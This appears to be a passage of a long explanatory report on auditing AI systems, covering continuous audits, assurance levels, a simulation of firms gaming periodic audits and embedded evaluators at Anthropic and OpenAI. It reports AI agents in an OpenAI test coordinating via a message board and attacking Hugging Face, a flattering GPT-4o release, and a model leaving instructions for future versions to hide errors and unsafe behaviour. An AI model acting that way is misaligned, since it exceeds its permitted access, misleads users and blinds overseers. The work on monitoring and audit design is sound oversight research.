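Reading the agents' transcripts would have been more informative than looking at scores. If 4% of agents were using the board, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. The 4% is an assumption, since OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. The auditor would also need software to search transcripts this long, which would risk the errors that the investigators encountered.

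OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions as they work, and says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, it comes from OpenAI's own test on an incident it already understood, and checking it was outside the investigators' scope.

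Monitoring also depends on what people do with an alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert, an explanation and an opportunity to stop the test, but they let it continue. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, that rule might have made more difference than a better detector.

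An event-triggered audit could also have helped. The outage on 4 July led to an investigation, but the repairs dealt mainly with weaknesses in the software. An auditor asked to decide whether it was safe to resume would also have had to ask why the agents had built a message board and whether they would do it again.

### Release as a form of testing

Developers can reply that no set of tests will cover every behaviour, so a company should release a model gradually, watch how people use it and withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues give this view some support, writing that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. OpenAI also argues that real use helps it spot subtle problems. It replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within about five days of starting the release, and none of its tests at the time would have found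 the problem sooner.

However, OpenAI expanded the release from a small trial to all users in two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would still have reached about 5 million people a week, probably enough for complaints to emerge. But more stages help only if the company looks for the right signs at each one, and the small trial, itself a stage, failed because OpenAI was measuring approval.

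Some harm also happens before a company can withdraw the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply and acted on it, and restoring the old version on Monday would not have undone the damage.

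The argument is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack. The research model was never released, so a gradual release could not have protected anyone, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI could have started with fewer agents, but some collective behaviour appears only in large groups. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one agent finds a way in is 63% with 1,000 agents but 1% with ten. A trial with ten agents would almost certainly have looked safe, so before launching the rest, OpenAI needed reliable isolation and staff prepared to stop the test.

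## Proposals to audit continuously

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days because staff were watching how it behaved in use. Advocates of continuous auditing want outside auditors to keep watching in the same way after they have reported a result. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems change after an audit, and so does the way people use them.
2. An audit result describes the system on the date of the test.
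3. A change can cause harm before the next audit.
4. Auditors should therefore renew their assurance as fast as the thing they are assuring changes.

### How far the argument goes

The first premise is true of many systems, though they change at very different speeds. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, leading AI companies release a major model about every 110 days, so more than three releases can fall between two yearly audits. A simple scoring formula may stay the same for years. Threats can also change while a system stays the same. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals who used its model for cyberattacks were still directing the operations themselves. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

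The second premise is true of the measurement, but a conclusion can still hold after the measured value changes. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities shrank over thirteen months, yet the model would have failed a strict limit on that preference both times it was measured.

As for the third premise, the likely harm depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a harmful change happens on a random date and each audit has a probability p of finding it. The average delay before discovery is

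interval × (1/p − 1/2)

If every audit is certain to find a fault, the fault lasts six months on average with yearly audits and two weeks with monthly ones. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding it, the fault lasts a year and a half on average with yearly audits and a month and a half with monthly ones. These averages assume that each audit has a fresh chance of success, which is reasonable if the auditor draws new test cases each time. But if she measures the wrong thing, the chance is zero, and every audit misses the fault for the same reason.

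More frequent audits therefore work best against drift. They also help with behaviour that appears only in use, provided the auditor measures something that reveals it. They do little to correct a wrong metric. Daily testing, for example, would not have settled the dispute over how to define fairness for COMPAS. They also do not expose false answers, because the bank that changed two answers for the regulator could do so at every audit.

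The conclusion is also too strong. An auditor needs to know when her result is no longer true, and checking for that can take much less work than proving the result again every week. A provider could also keep the system fixed between audits, or let the auditor test each change before customers receive it.

### A definition and a survey of tools

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, found no established research on the subject and proposed a definition. They describe continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left out "principles" because software cannot check a principle such as fairness until someone has turned it into a measurable standard. If someone chooses the wrong metric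 at that stage, the mistake precedes the monitoring.

They then scored published auditing tools and frameworks, giving one point for each of six features: working in nearly real time, repeating regularly, collecting data, running automatically, using criteria fixed in advance and serving a legal requirement. Of the 38 entries in their table, eight score five or six points (their text says seven) and 19 score two or fewer. Serving a legal requirement earns the same point as repeating regularly, so two of the top eight are there without repeating regularly.

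Minkkinen and colleagues consider an audit continuous if it runs in real time, repeats and is automated. Only eight of the 38 entries in their survey have all three features, and five of those are frameworks, which they distinguish from tools that an auditor can apply directly. One of the tools is Fairlearn, open-source software that measures differences in how a model treats groups of people and helps developers reduce them. The survey is four years old, and its scores reflect what each publication described, not how well the tools worked.

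### Matching the interval to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing different parts of an AI company at different intervals. Auditors would examine slow-changing parts, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, including the model's answers, its configuration and patterns of use.

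Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers and define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review was complete. Aviation similarly requires an organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Deciding which changes are material is difficult for AI. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error matters, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on any.

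*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* weighs the benefit of fresher results against the burden on the people being audited. It rates findings about models as the quickest to go out of date and findings about governance as the slowest. But each additional audit requires interviews, documents and follow-up, often from staff who work on safety. The paper treats yearly audits as the baseline and suggests quarterly ones for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident. For unexpected problems, it suggests rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, which is up to half the time between major releases. It describes automation as most useful for controls such as logging and access rights, because software can collect that evidence without interrupting anyone.

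Long intervals between governance audits make sense for reviewing policies, which change rarely, but are riskier for checking whether staff follow those policies. The paper gives the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling security risks but failed to patch known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach.

### Levels of assurance

A recent audit can still be superficial. An auditor who reads the company's own dashboard every morning has current information, but she relies on the company to report it accurately. Brundage and colleagues therefore base their four proposed assurance levels on how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

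| Assurance level | Typical length | Monitoring for changes | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | None | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some, including whether the audited model is the one in use | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
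| 3, high | Several years | Extensive | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

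Monitoring and auditors' access both increase at each level. At level 3, auditors can examine the model's internals, read internal communications about safety and investigate any area of concern. A company that bought only the monitoring software would get more up-to-date results but would not reach level 3. Even at that level, the auditors assume that their monitoring works as intended.

### One company over a year

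Calder is an invented company whose language model decides loan applications for banks. In January an auditor reads Calder's rules for approving releases, interviews staff and tests the model. The model approves 57% of men and 54% of women, a gap of 3 percentage points, which is within the tolerance of 5. Her certificate specifies the model version and its standing instructions, and covers only personal loans. From then on, software records every change to the configuration and sends the model 1,000 test applications from each group every week.

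Calder rewrites the standing instructions in March. The auditor sees the change the same day and repeats the test on a larger sample. The gap is now 0.04, so the certificate remains valid.

In May, Calder tells the auditor that it plans to replace the model, which triggers a review. The new model has a gap of 0.09, which is 0.04 above the tolerance, and Calder spends three weeks correcting it before the release. If the auditor had come only once a year, the banks would have used the faulty model until January. With 10,000 women applying each month and the men's approval rate unchanged, over those eight months it would have refused 0.04 × 10,000 × 8 = 3,200 more women than a model at the limit of the tolerance.

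In July the model stays the same, but some banks begin using it for small-business loans. The usage records show this change, but the weekly test does not because it contains only personal loans. The auditor tells the banks that her certificate does not cover the new use and starts writing business loan applications to test it.

In September the head of safety leaves the company, and Calder transfers her veto over releases to the sales director. Software that monitors the model cannot detect this, so the auditor finds out only at the next yearly review, four months later. If Calder had been required to report such changes, this one would have triggered an earlier review.

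All year, the model offers women higher interest rates than men with similar finances. The weekly test compares approvals, not interest rates, so none of its 52 reports shows the difference. Calder's auditor would have to notice a complaint or think of a new question herself to find the fault.

### Cost and false alarms

Repeating a level 1 audit at every major release would cost a leading AI company about $1 million to $2 million a year, based on the estimates above and a release every 110 days. For a similar amount, the company could buy one level 2 audit, which is more thorough. Automation could reduce the cost, but Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need more computing power as the stakes rise, which may cancel the savings. A better way to limit the cost is to use cheap checks, such as the hourly test with the letter "x", to decide when to pay for expensive ones.

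Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. Calder's gap in January is 0.03, within the tolerance of 0.05. But with 1,000 applications from each group, the standard error is about 0.022, so the measured gap exceeds 0.05 in about 18% of weeks, or more than nine times a year, even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 applications from each group, there would be about one false alarm every eight years. The auditor can also check again after an alarm before she questions the certificate.

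An auditor who writes the applications herself can easily enlarge her sample, but she cannot do the same with real borrowers. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the correct answers may arrive late or not at all. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. They suggest that auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a rule and intervene when that risk passes a threshold. Some of the statistical methods they cite limit the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the auditor checks. With these methods, she needs more evidence before raising an alarm, so she reacts more slowly to small changes.

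### Data security

Continuous monitoring requires a steady flow of sensitive data, such as users' conversations, security logs or details of the model, so the risk of a leak lasts as long as the monitoring does. As with deeper access to models, one safeguard is to let auditors run their tests without copying anything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with secure hardware that protects both sides' information and software from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

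### Who audits the audit tools

Automated auditing tools can fail too. Vadlamani and colleagues note that if an AI model does the monitoring, it is natural to ask who audits the auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns of a possible "infinite regress", in which every tool needs another tool to check it.

A practical test can end the regress. Calder's auditor could occasionally connect her software to a model with a known gap of 0.09 and record how often it raises an alarm. This would measure how well the software detects faults like the planted one, but not faults she had not imagined. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Such a body could find a careless auditor, but it would need technical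 skills that are already scarce among auditors.

### Audits and a company's own monitoring

The hardest objection to continuous auditing is that it can become indistinguishable from the company's own monitoring. Minkkinen and colleagues thought it most relevant to internal audit, because it requires continuous access to the system. Internal staff can detect drift as well as anyone, and faster than an outsider who has to ask for the data. But if they also choose the tests, hold the records and decide what to publish, customers have no independent assurance. An outside auditor could use the company's data and remain independent if she set the criteria, compared a random sample of the data with her own tests and could publish the result without permission.

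Long contracts also give evaluators more reason to avoid upsetting a company, since someone who needs access every day has more to lose than someone who visits once a year. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. This would reduce the financial pressure, but the company would still control access unless the law guaranteed it.

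### Audit intervals in law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, which has no firm definition but is weaker than a guarantee. A recommendation algorithm can change considerably within a year, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) identifies a problem that more frequent audits would not solve. The audited company sets the first version of the benchmarks, and an auditor who considers them inadequate can still give a positive opinion "with comments", meant to improve the company's later benchmarks. A poor metric could therefore survive several yearly audits, although the comments might gradually improve it.

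Britain's Online Safety Act instead lets the regulator, Ofcom, commission a report from a "skilled person", for example when it suspects that a platform has broken the rules. This is close to an event-triggered audit. Terzis and colleagues note that Ofcom expects to use this power only in more serious cases, so its use depends on Ofcom already having some sign of a problem.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to continuous auditing. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. But providers do this themselves, so it is monitoring rather than an outside audit. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

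In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028. California has focused first on who does the auditing. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should define an adequate AI audit and require the companies that build the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. A law can require yearly audits, but for them to be useful it also has to specify what the auditor must examine.

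## How a firm could game repeated audits

When a law requires audits at fixed intervals, a company knows when to expect them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a computer simulation to examine how a firm could exploit this and which changes to the audit would stop it.

The simulated firm reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. Burnat and Davidson based the timing on the six-monthly reports that EU law requires of very large platforms, so the 12 rounds represent six years. The figure is a share, such as the share of scam complaints that a platform resolves within a day, and a higher share makes the firm look better. The true share starts at 0.5 and moves up or down at random, typically by about 0.02 a round.

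The auditor chooses her policy before the first round. In the main runs she also publishes her schedule, and the firm then picks a strategy. Neither side can change its plan later, but a plan may include responses to what happens as the rounds proceed.

### The acceptance rule

In each round she checks, the auditor learns the true share and compares it with the firm's report. She can't expect an exact match, because an honest firm that uses a sample will be slightly off by chance. She therefore flags a report only if

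|reported share − true share| > tolerance + 1.96 × √(reported share × (1 − reported share) / n)

where n is the number of cases behind the report. The square root is the standard error, and the factor 1.96 means that she wrongly flags about 5% of honest reports. The tolerance is zero in the main runs.

At a share of 0.5, the limit is about 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100. Suppose the platform resolves 50% of complaints within a day but reports 55%. The auditor flags the false figure if the report covers 1,000 complaints but accepts it if the report covers only 100, because a 5-percentage-point difference could easily be chance in such a small sample. With a tolerance of 0.05, she would accept it in both cases.

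### Five ways to misreport

A firm can delay by reporting the figure from two rounds earlier. This makes the firm look better only while its performance is getting worse. In the simulation, performance is as likely to improve as to decline, so the firm gains nothing on average. The delay often goes unnoticed because the share usually changes by less than 0.031 in two rounds.

A firm with a fixed bias adds 0.05 to every figure, for example by always using the most favourable reading of a vague definition. Alternatively, a firm can calculate the share in five defensible ways each round and report the highest result. Each simulated estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the five is about 0.045 too high.

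A firm can also shrink its sample. When the true share falls below 0.40, this firm bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05 to the result. A firm that knows the audit schedule can report honestly in the rounds the auditor will check and add 0.05 in all the others.

### What the auditor catches

The auditor can follow one of five policies. She can check only the sixth round, every third round, or four random rounds announced in advance. She can also check every third round and reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth policy, escalation, she plans to check the fifth and ninth rounds, but if she finds a gap above 0.04, she checks every round after that.

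The table shows how many rounds pass before the round in which she flags the firm, averaged over 30 runs. A run in which she never flags it counts as 12. The runs with the shrunken sample start from a true share of 0.30, so that the firm uses the tactic in almost every round.

| Firm's strategy | Sixth round only | Every third round | Four announced random rounds | Every third round, minimum 500 cases | Escalation |
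|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Fixed bias of 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shrunken sample | never | never | never | 2 | never |
| Honest only when audited | never | never | never | never | never |

Under every policy, the auditor catches a fixed bias at her first check, so only the date of that check matters. The random schedule does slightly better than the regular one because its first check tends to come earlier. A firm that has seen the random schedule knows when each check will happen, even though the dates were chosen at random.

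The bottom row follows from the set-up, because the auditor finds nothing if the firm is honest whenever she looks. Air pollution in the United States provides some evidence on whether real organisations behave this way. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar for monitoring sites that measure fine particles on one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared those days with the others using 13 years of satellite images.

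Pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap at sites that measured every day. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days. The calendar is unrelated to the weather or factory schedules, so Zou can be fairly confident that the monitoring caused the difference. However, the average effect was small, and much smaller than the complete switch in the simulation.

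### When the firm controls the sample

Auditing every round would stop a firm that is honest only when audited, but not one that shrinks its sample. A bias of 0.05 is above the limit for 1,000 cases and below the limit for 100. If the firm reports on 100 cases each time, the auditor can check all 12 reports and accept every one. Burnat and Davidson prove that this works for any bias between the two limits. More frequent audits leave fewer rounds in which to hide a false report, but they don't strengthen the weak evidence that a small sample provides.

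The proof assumes that the auditor judges each report separately. She could detect smaller biases by combining the reports, which the simulation does not include. Sampling error should make an honest firm's figures too high in some rounds and too low in others, while a steady bias shifts them in the same direction every time. Over 12 reports of 100 cases each, the limit for the average gap is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,200), or 0.028, so she would flag a steady bias of 0.05 but could still miss a smaller one.

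More checks also mean more false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest firm with normal sampling error and four regular audits, the auditor wrongly flagged it at least once in 16.5% of runs. Raising the limit to allow for repeated checks cut that share to 4%. But the auditor then needed an average of 4.2 rounds to catch the firm that reports the highest of five estimates, up from 2.7.

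A minimum sample size is a more direct remedy. With 500 cases, the limit is about 0.044, so a bias of 0.05 exceeds it and is detectable again. In the simulation, the auditor rejects any report with fewer than 500 cases, so she catches the firm at her first check without needing this calculation.

An auditor who requires at least 500 complaints also rejects an honest platform that received only 300. Unless she knows the total, she cannot tell it from one that left out 700. Meta's settlement over housing ads instead exempted ads with fewer than 300 views, which avoids punishing small ads for chance variation but leaves them unchecked. A minimum also does not stop a firm from picking its 500 most favourable cases, so the auditor should draw the sample herself where she can.

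Pollution monitoring offers a parallel. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examined whether monitors tended to stop recording when local governments expected dirty air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the study found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. These patterns are suspicious but don't by themselves prove that anyone switched a monitor off deliberately.

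If too many measurements are missing in the US Acid Rain Program, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest recent value, according to a guest on the podcast Resources Radio. A polluter then gains nothing by leaving out a bad day's measurements, and the guest said that compliance with the data rules is very high. An AI auditor could similarly assume that complaints missing from a report went as badly as those in the platform's worst recent round. This would suit the honest platform with 300 complaints better than a fixed minimum would, because that platform has no missing cases to fill in.

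### What escalation adds

An auditor who escalates can check rounds that a fixed schedule would skip. If the firm's reports have a fixed bias, she sees the gap in the fifth round and then checks every remaining round. Four of the 12 false reports go unchecked, compared with eight when she audits every third round. However, she sees her first report later because she starts with fewer planned audits.

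Escalation fails against the shrunken sample. The gap of 0.05 makes the auditor suspicious enough to check eight rounds in all, but every report is within the wide limit for 100 cases, so she never flags the firm. When she is suspicious, she should demand a larger sample as well as more reports. Burnat and Davidson suggest that future policies consider both the size of past gaps and changes in the sample.

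A low threshold for suspicion also leads to unnecessary audits of honest firms, especially those with little data. If the true share is 0.5, an honest firm's sampling error exceeds 0.04 about 1% of the time with 1,000 cases, but about 42% of the time with 100 cases.

Escalation is useless against a firm that knows when the planned audits will happen. The firm reports honestly in the audited rounds, 5 and 9, so it never arouses suspicion, and it misreports in the other ten.

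### Keeping the schedule secret

Burnat and Davidson then let the auditor draw four rounds at random without telling the firm which ones. They tried two simple strategies for the firm. In one, it misreported every time. In the other, it guessed which four rounds would be drawn, reported honestly in those and misreported in the other eight. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds respectively.

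Both strategies are reckless, because they involve so much misreporting. A more cautious firm would do better. If it misreports in three of the 12 rounds, it escapes only if all four audits fall among the other nine:

C(9,4) / C(12,4) = 126 / 495 ≈ 25%

Here C(12,4) is the number of ways to choose four rounds out of 12. By the same method, a firm that misreports once escapes detection 67% of the time, and one that misreports six times escapes 3% of the time. Secrecy therefore makes frequent misreporting very risky, but a single false report in an important round will probably go unnoticed.

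If the total is fixed at four audits, a firm that has been through all four knows that the remaining rounds are safe. The auditor could instead give each round a separate one-in-three chance of an audit. A firm that misreports three times would then escape slightly more often, about 30% of the time, but it would never know in advance that a round was safe.

Inspectors visit US nursing homes unannounced, but 74% of visits come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so homes can roughly predict them. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is very unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients are more likely to die in the periods of low effort. In the paper's model, making the timing unpredictable would save as many lives as carrying out 10% more inspections. The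 regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week, because random timing leaves some homes unvisited for longer.

For reports like those in the simulation, the auditor can fairly easily keep her choice of which ones to check secret. She can decide whether to check a report after the firm submits it, so nobody can leak the schedule. This requires the firm to keep the underlying records in a form it cannot alter later. Tests of a live system are harder to hide, because the provider may recognise the auditor's queries as they arrive.

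### What the simulation leaves out

Burnat and Davidson offer their model as a stress test of audit rules and make no claim about how often firms use these tactics. The six-monthly timing comes from EU law, but they chose the bias of 0.05 and the tenfold difference in sample size because those values make the tactics work. An earlier study of the EU's database of moderation decisions found inconsistencies in what platforms report. That study did not establish whether the inconsistencies were intentional, and Burnat and Davidson did not use its data to set the size of the bias.

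The model also has no penalties, and the simulated firm continues as before even when the auditor flags it, so the model cannot show which strategy a firm would prefer. Suppose each false report earns the firm €1 million, which it keeps even if the auditor catches it. With four secret audits and a flat fine of €5 million, one false report loses money on average, because the expected fine is about €1.7 million. Twelve false reports would certainly bring the fine, but they would earn €12 million. A flat fine could therefore encourage the firm to cheat more, unless the regulator also took back the profits or stopped the misreporting after the first detection.

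Another generous assumption is that the auditor always learns the truth in the rounds she checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for less reliable auditors and considers one who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. She has a 0.8 × 8 / 20 = 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. If the simulated auditor also had an 80% chance of recognising a false report, the firm that misreports three times would escape 37% of the time instead of 25%. These figures again assume that the checks are independent.

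### Surprise inspections in Chilean fish markets

Unlike the simulated firm, real firms can learn from experience. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied how market vendors in Chile responded to inspections during a September 2015 ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Government inspectors fined offenders $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned 83 groups of markets to inspections on a predictable or an unpredictable schedule, with the same number of visits per week, and used 23 other groups for comparison. To measure sales between inspections, they sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake.

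Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The difference between the two schedules was significant (p = 0.036). Vendors who could predict the visits moved their sales to other days and markets, much like the simulated firm that is honest only when audited.

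Vendors also learned to pass inspections while breaking the rules. Some hid the fish in coolers behind the stall, and others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Across both schedules, inspections alone reduced sales of openly displayed fresh hake by 17.8 points. When the researchers included hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Counting only the fish on display would have overestimated the effect of inspections.

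Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections worked less well because vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7.0 points and less frequent ones by 16.2, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In their model, frequent inspections become more effective again in the long run. The trial is therefore much better evidence for unpredictable audits than for less frequent ones.

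Surprise inspections do not help everywhere. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections and found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards. With so few hospitals, they could have missed a modest effect. Hospitals may also gain less from a warning, since they cannot retrain staff or replace equipment in a few weeks, whereas a vendor can hide a fish in seconds. A provider can change a model's settings almost as quickly, so advance notice is probably a bigger problem in AI audits than in the Danish hospitals.

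## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They do not have to announce their visits, and they can read records that the company made before anyone planned to audit them. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

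On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could meet that commitment with an ordinary audit. Altman's pledge went further because it concerned how much the assessors could see.

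### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

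The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the question is important enough. METR's team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

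METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

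Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting group Accenture, will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, which has direct experience of an attack by AI agents.

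### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting those intentions.
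2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with training run results that include the rewards and available reasoning, and will be able to query versions of a model saved during training. It plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection.

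METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can examine saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring data. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of a model's training.

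Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training and help OpenAI correct faults. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That description is fair, because helping a developer fix its models is useful but doesn't give the public an independent assessment of them.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

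METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI differ in ways that affect what each can find and publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
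| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No approval needed | Conclusions are Apollo's own, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence for anything learned from staff |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
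| If the evaluator disagrees | It can dispute redactions publicly | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI is very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, she said, and none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees therefore cannot easily use this programme to report a problem in confidence.

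OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or request redactions simply because the information is unfavourable. If it refuses to confirm something Apollo heard from staff, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers still won't learn what the staff said.

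These protections make the programme more credible, but they do not give assessors employee-like access. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks it plausible that the programme meets the weaker commitment in the White House accord. He finds it telling that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still give assessors wider access later.

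### What METR found with deep access

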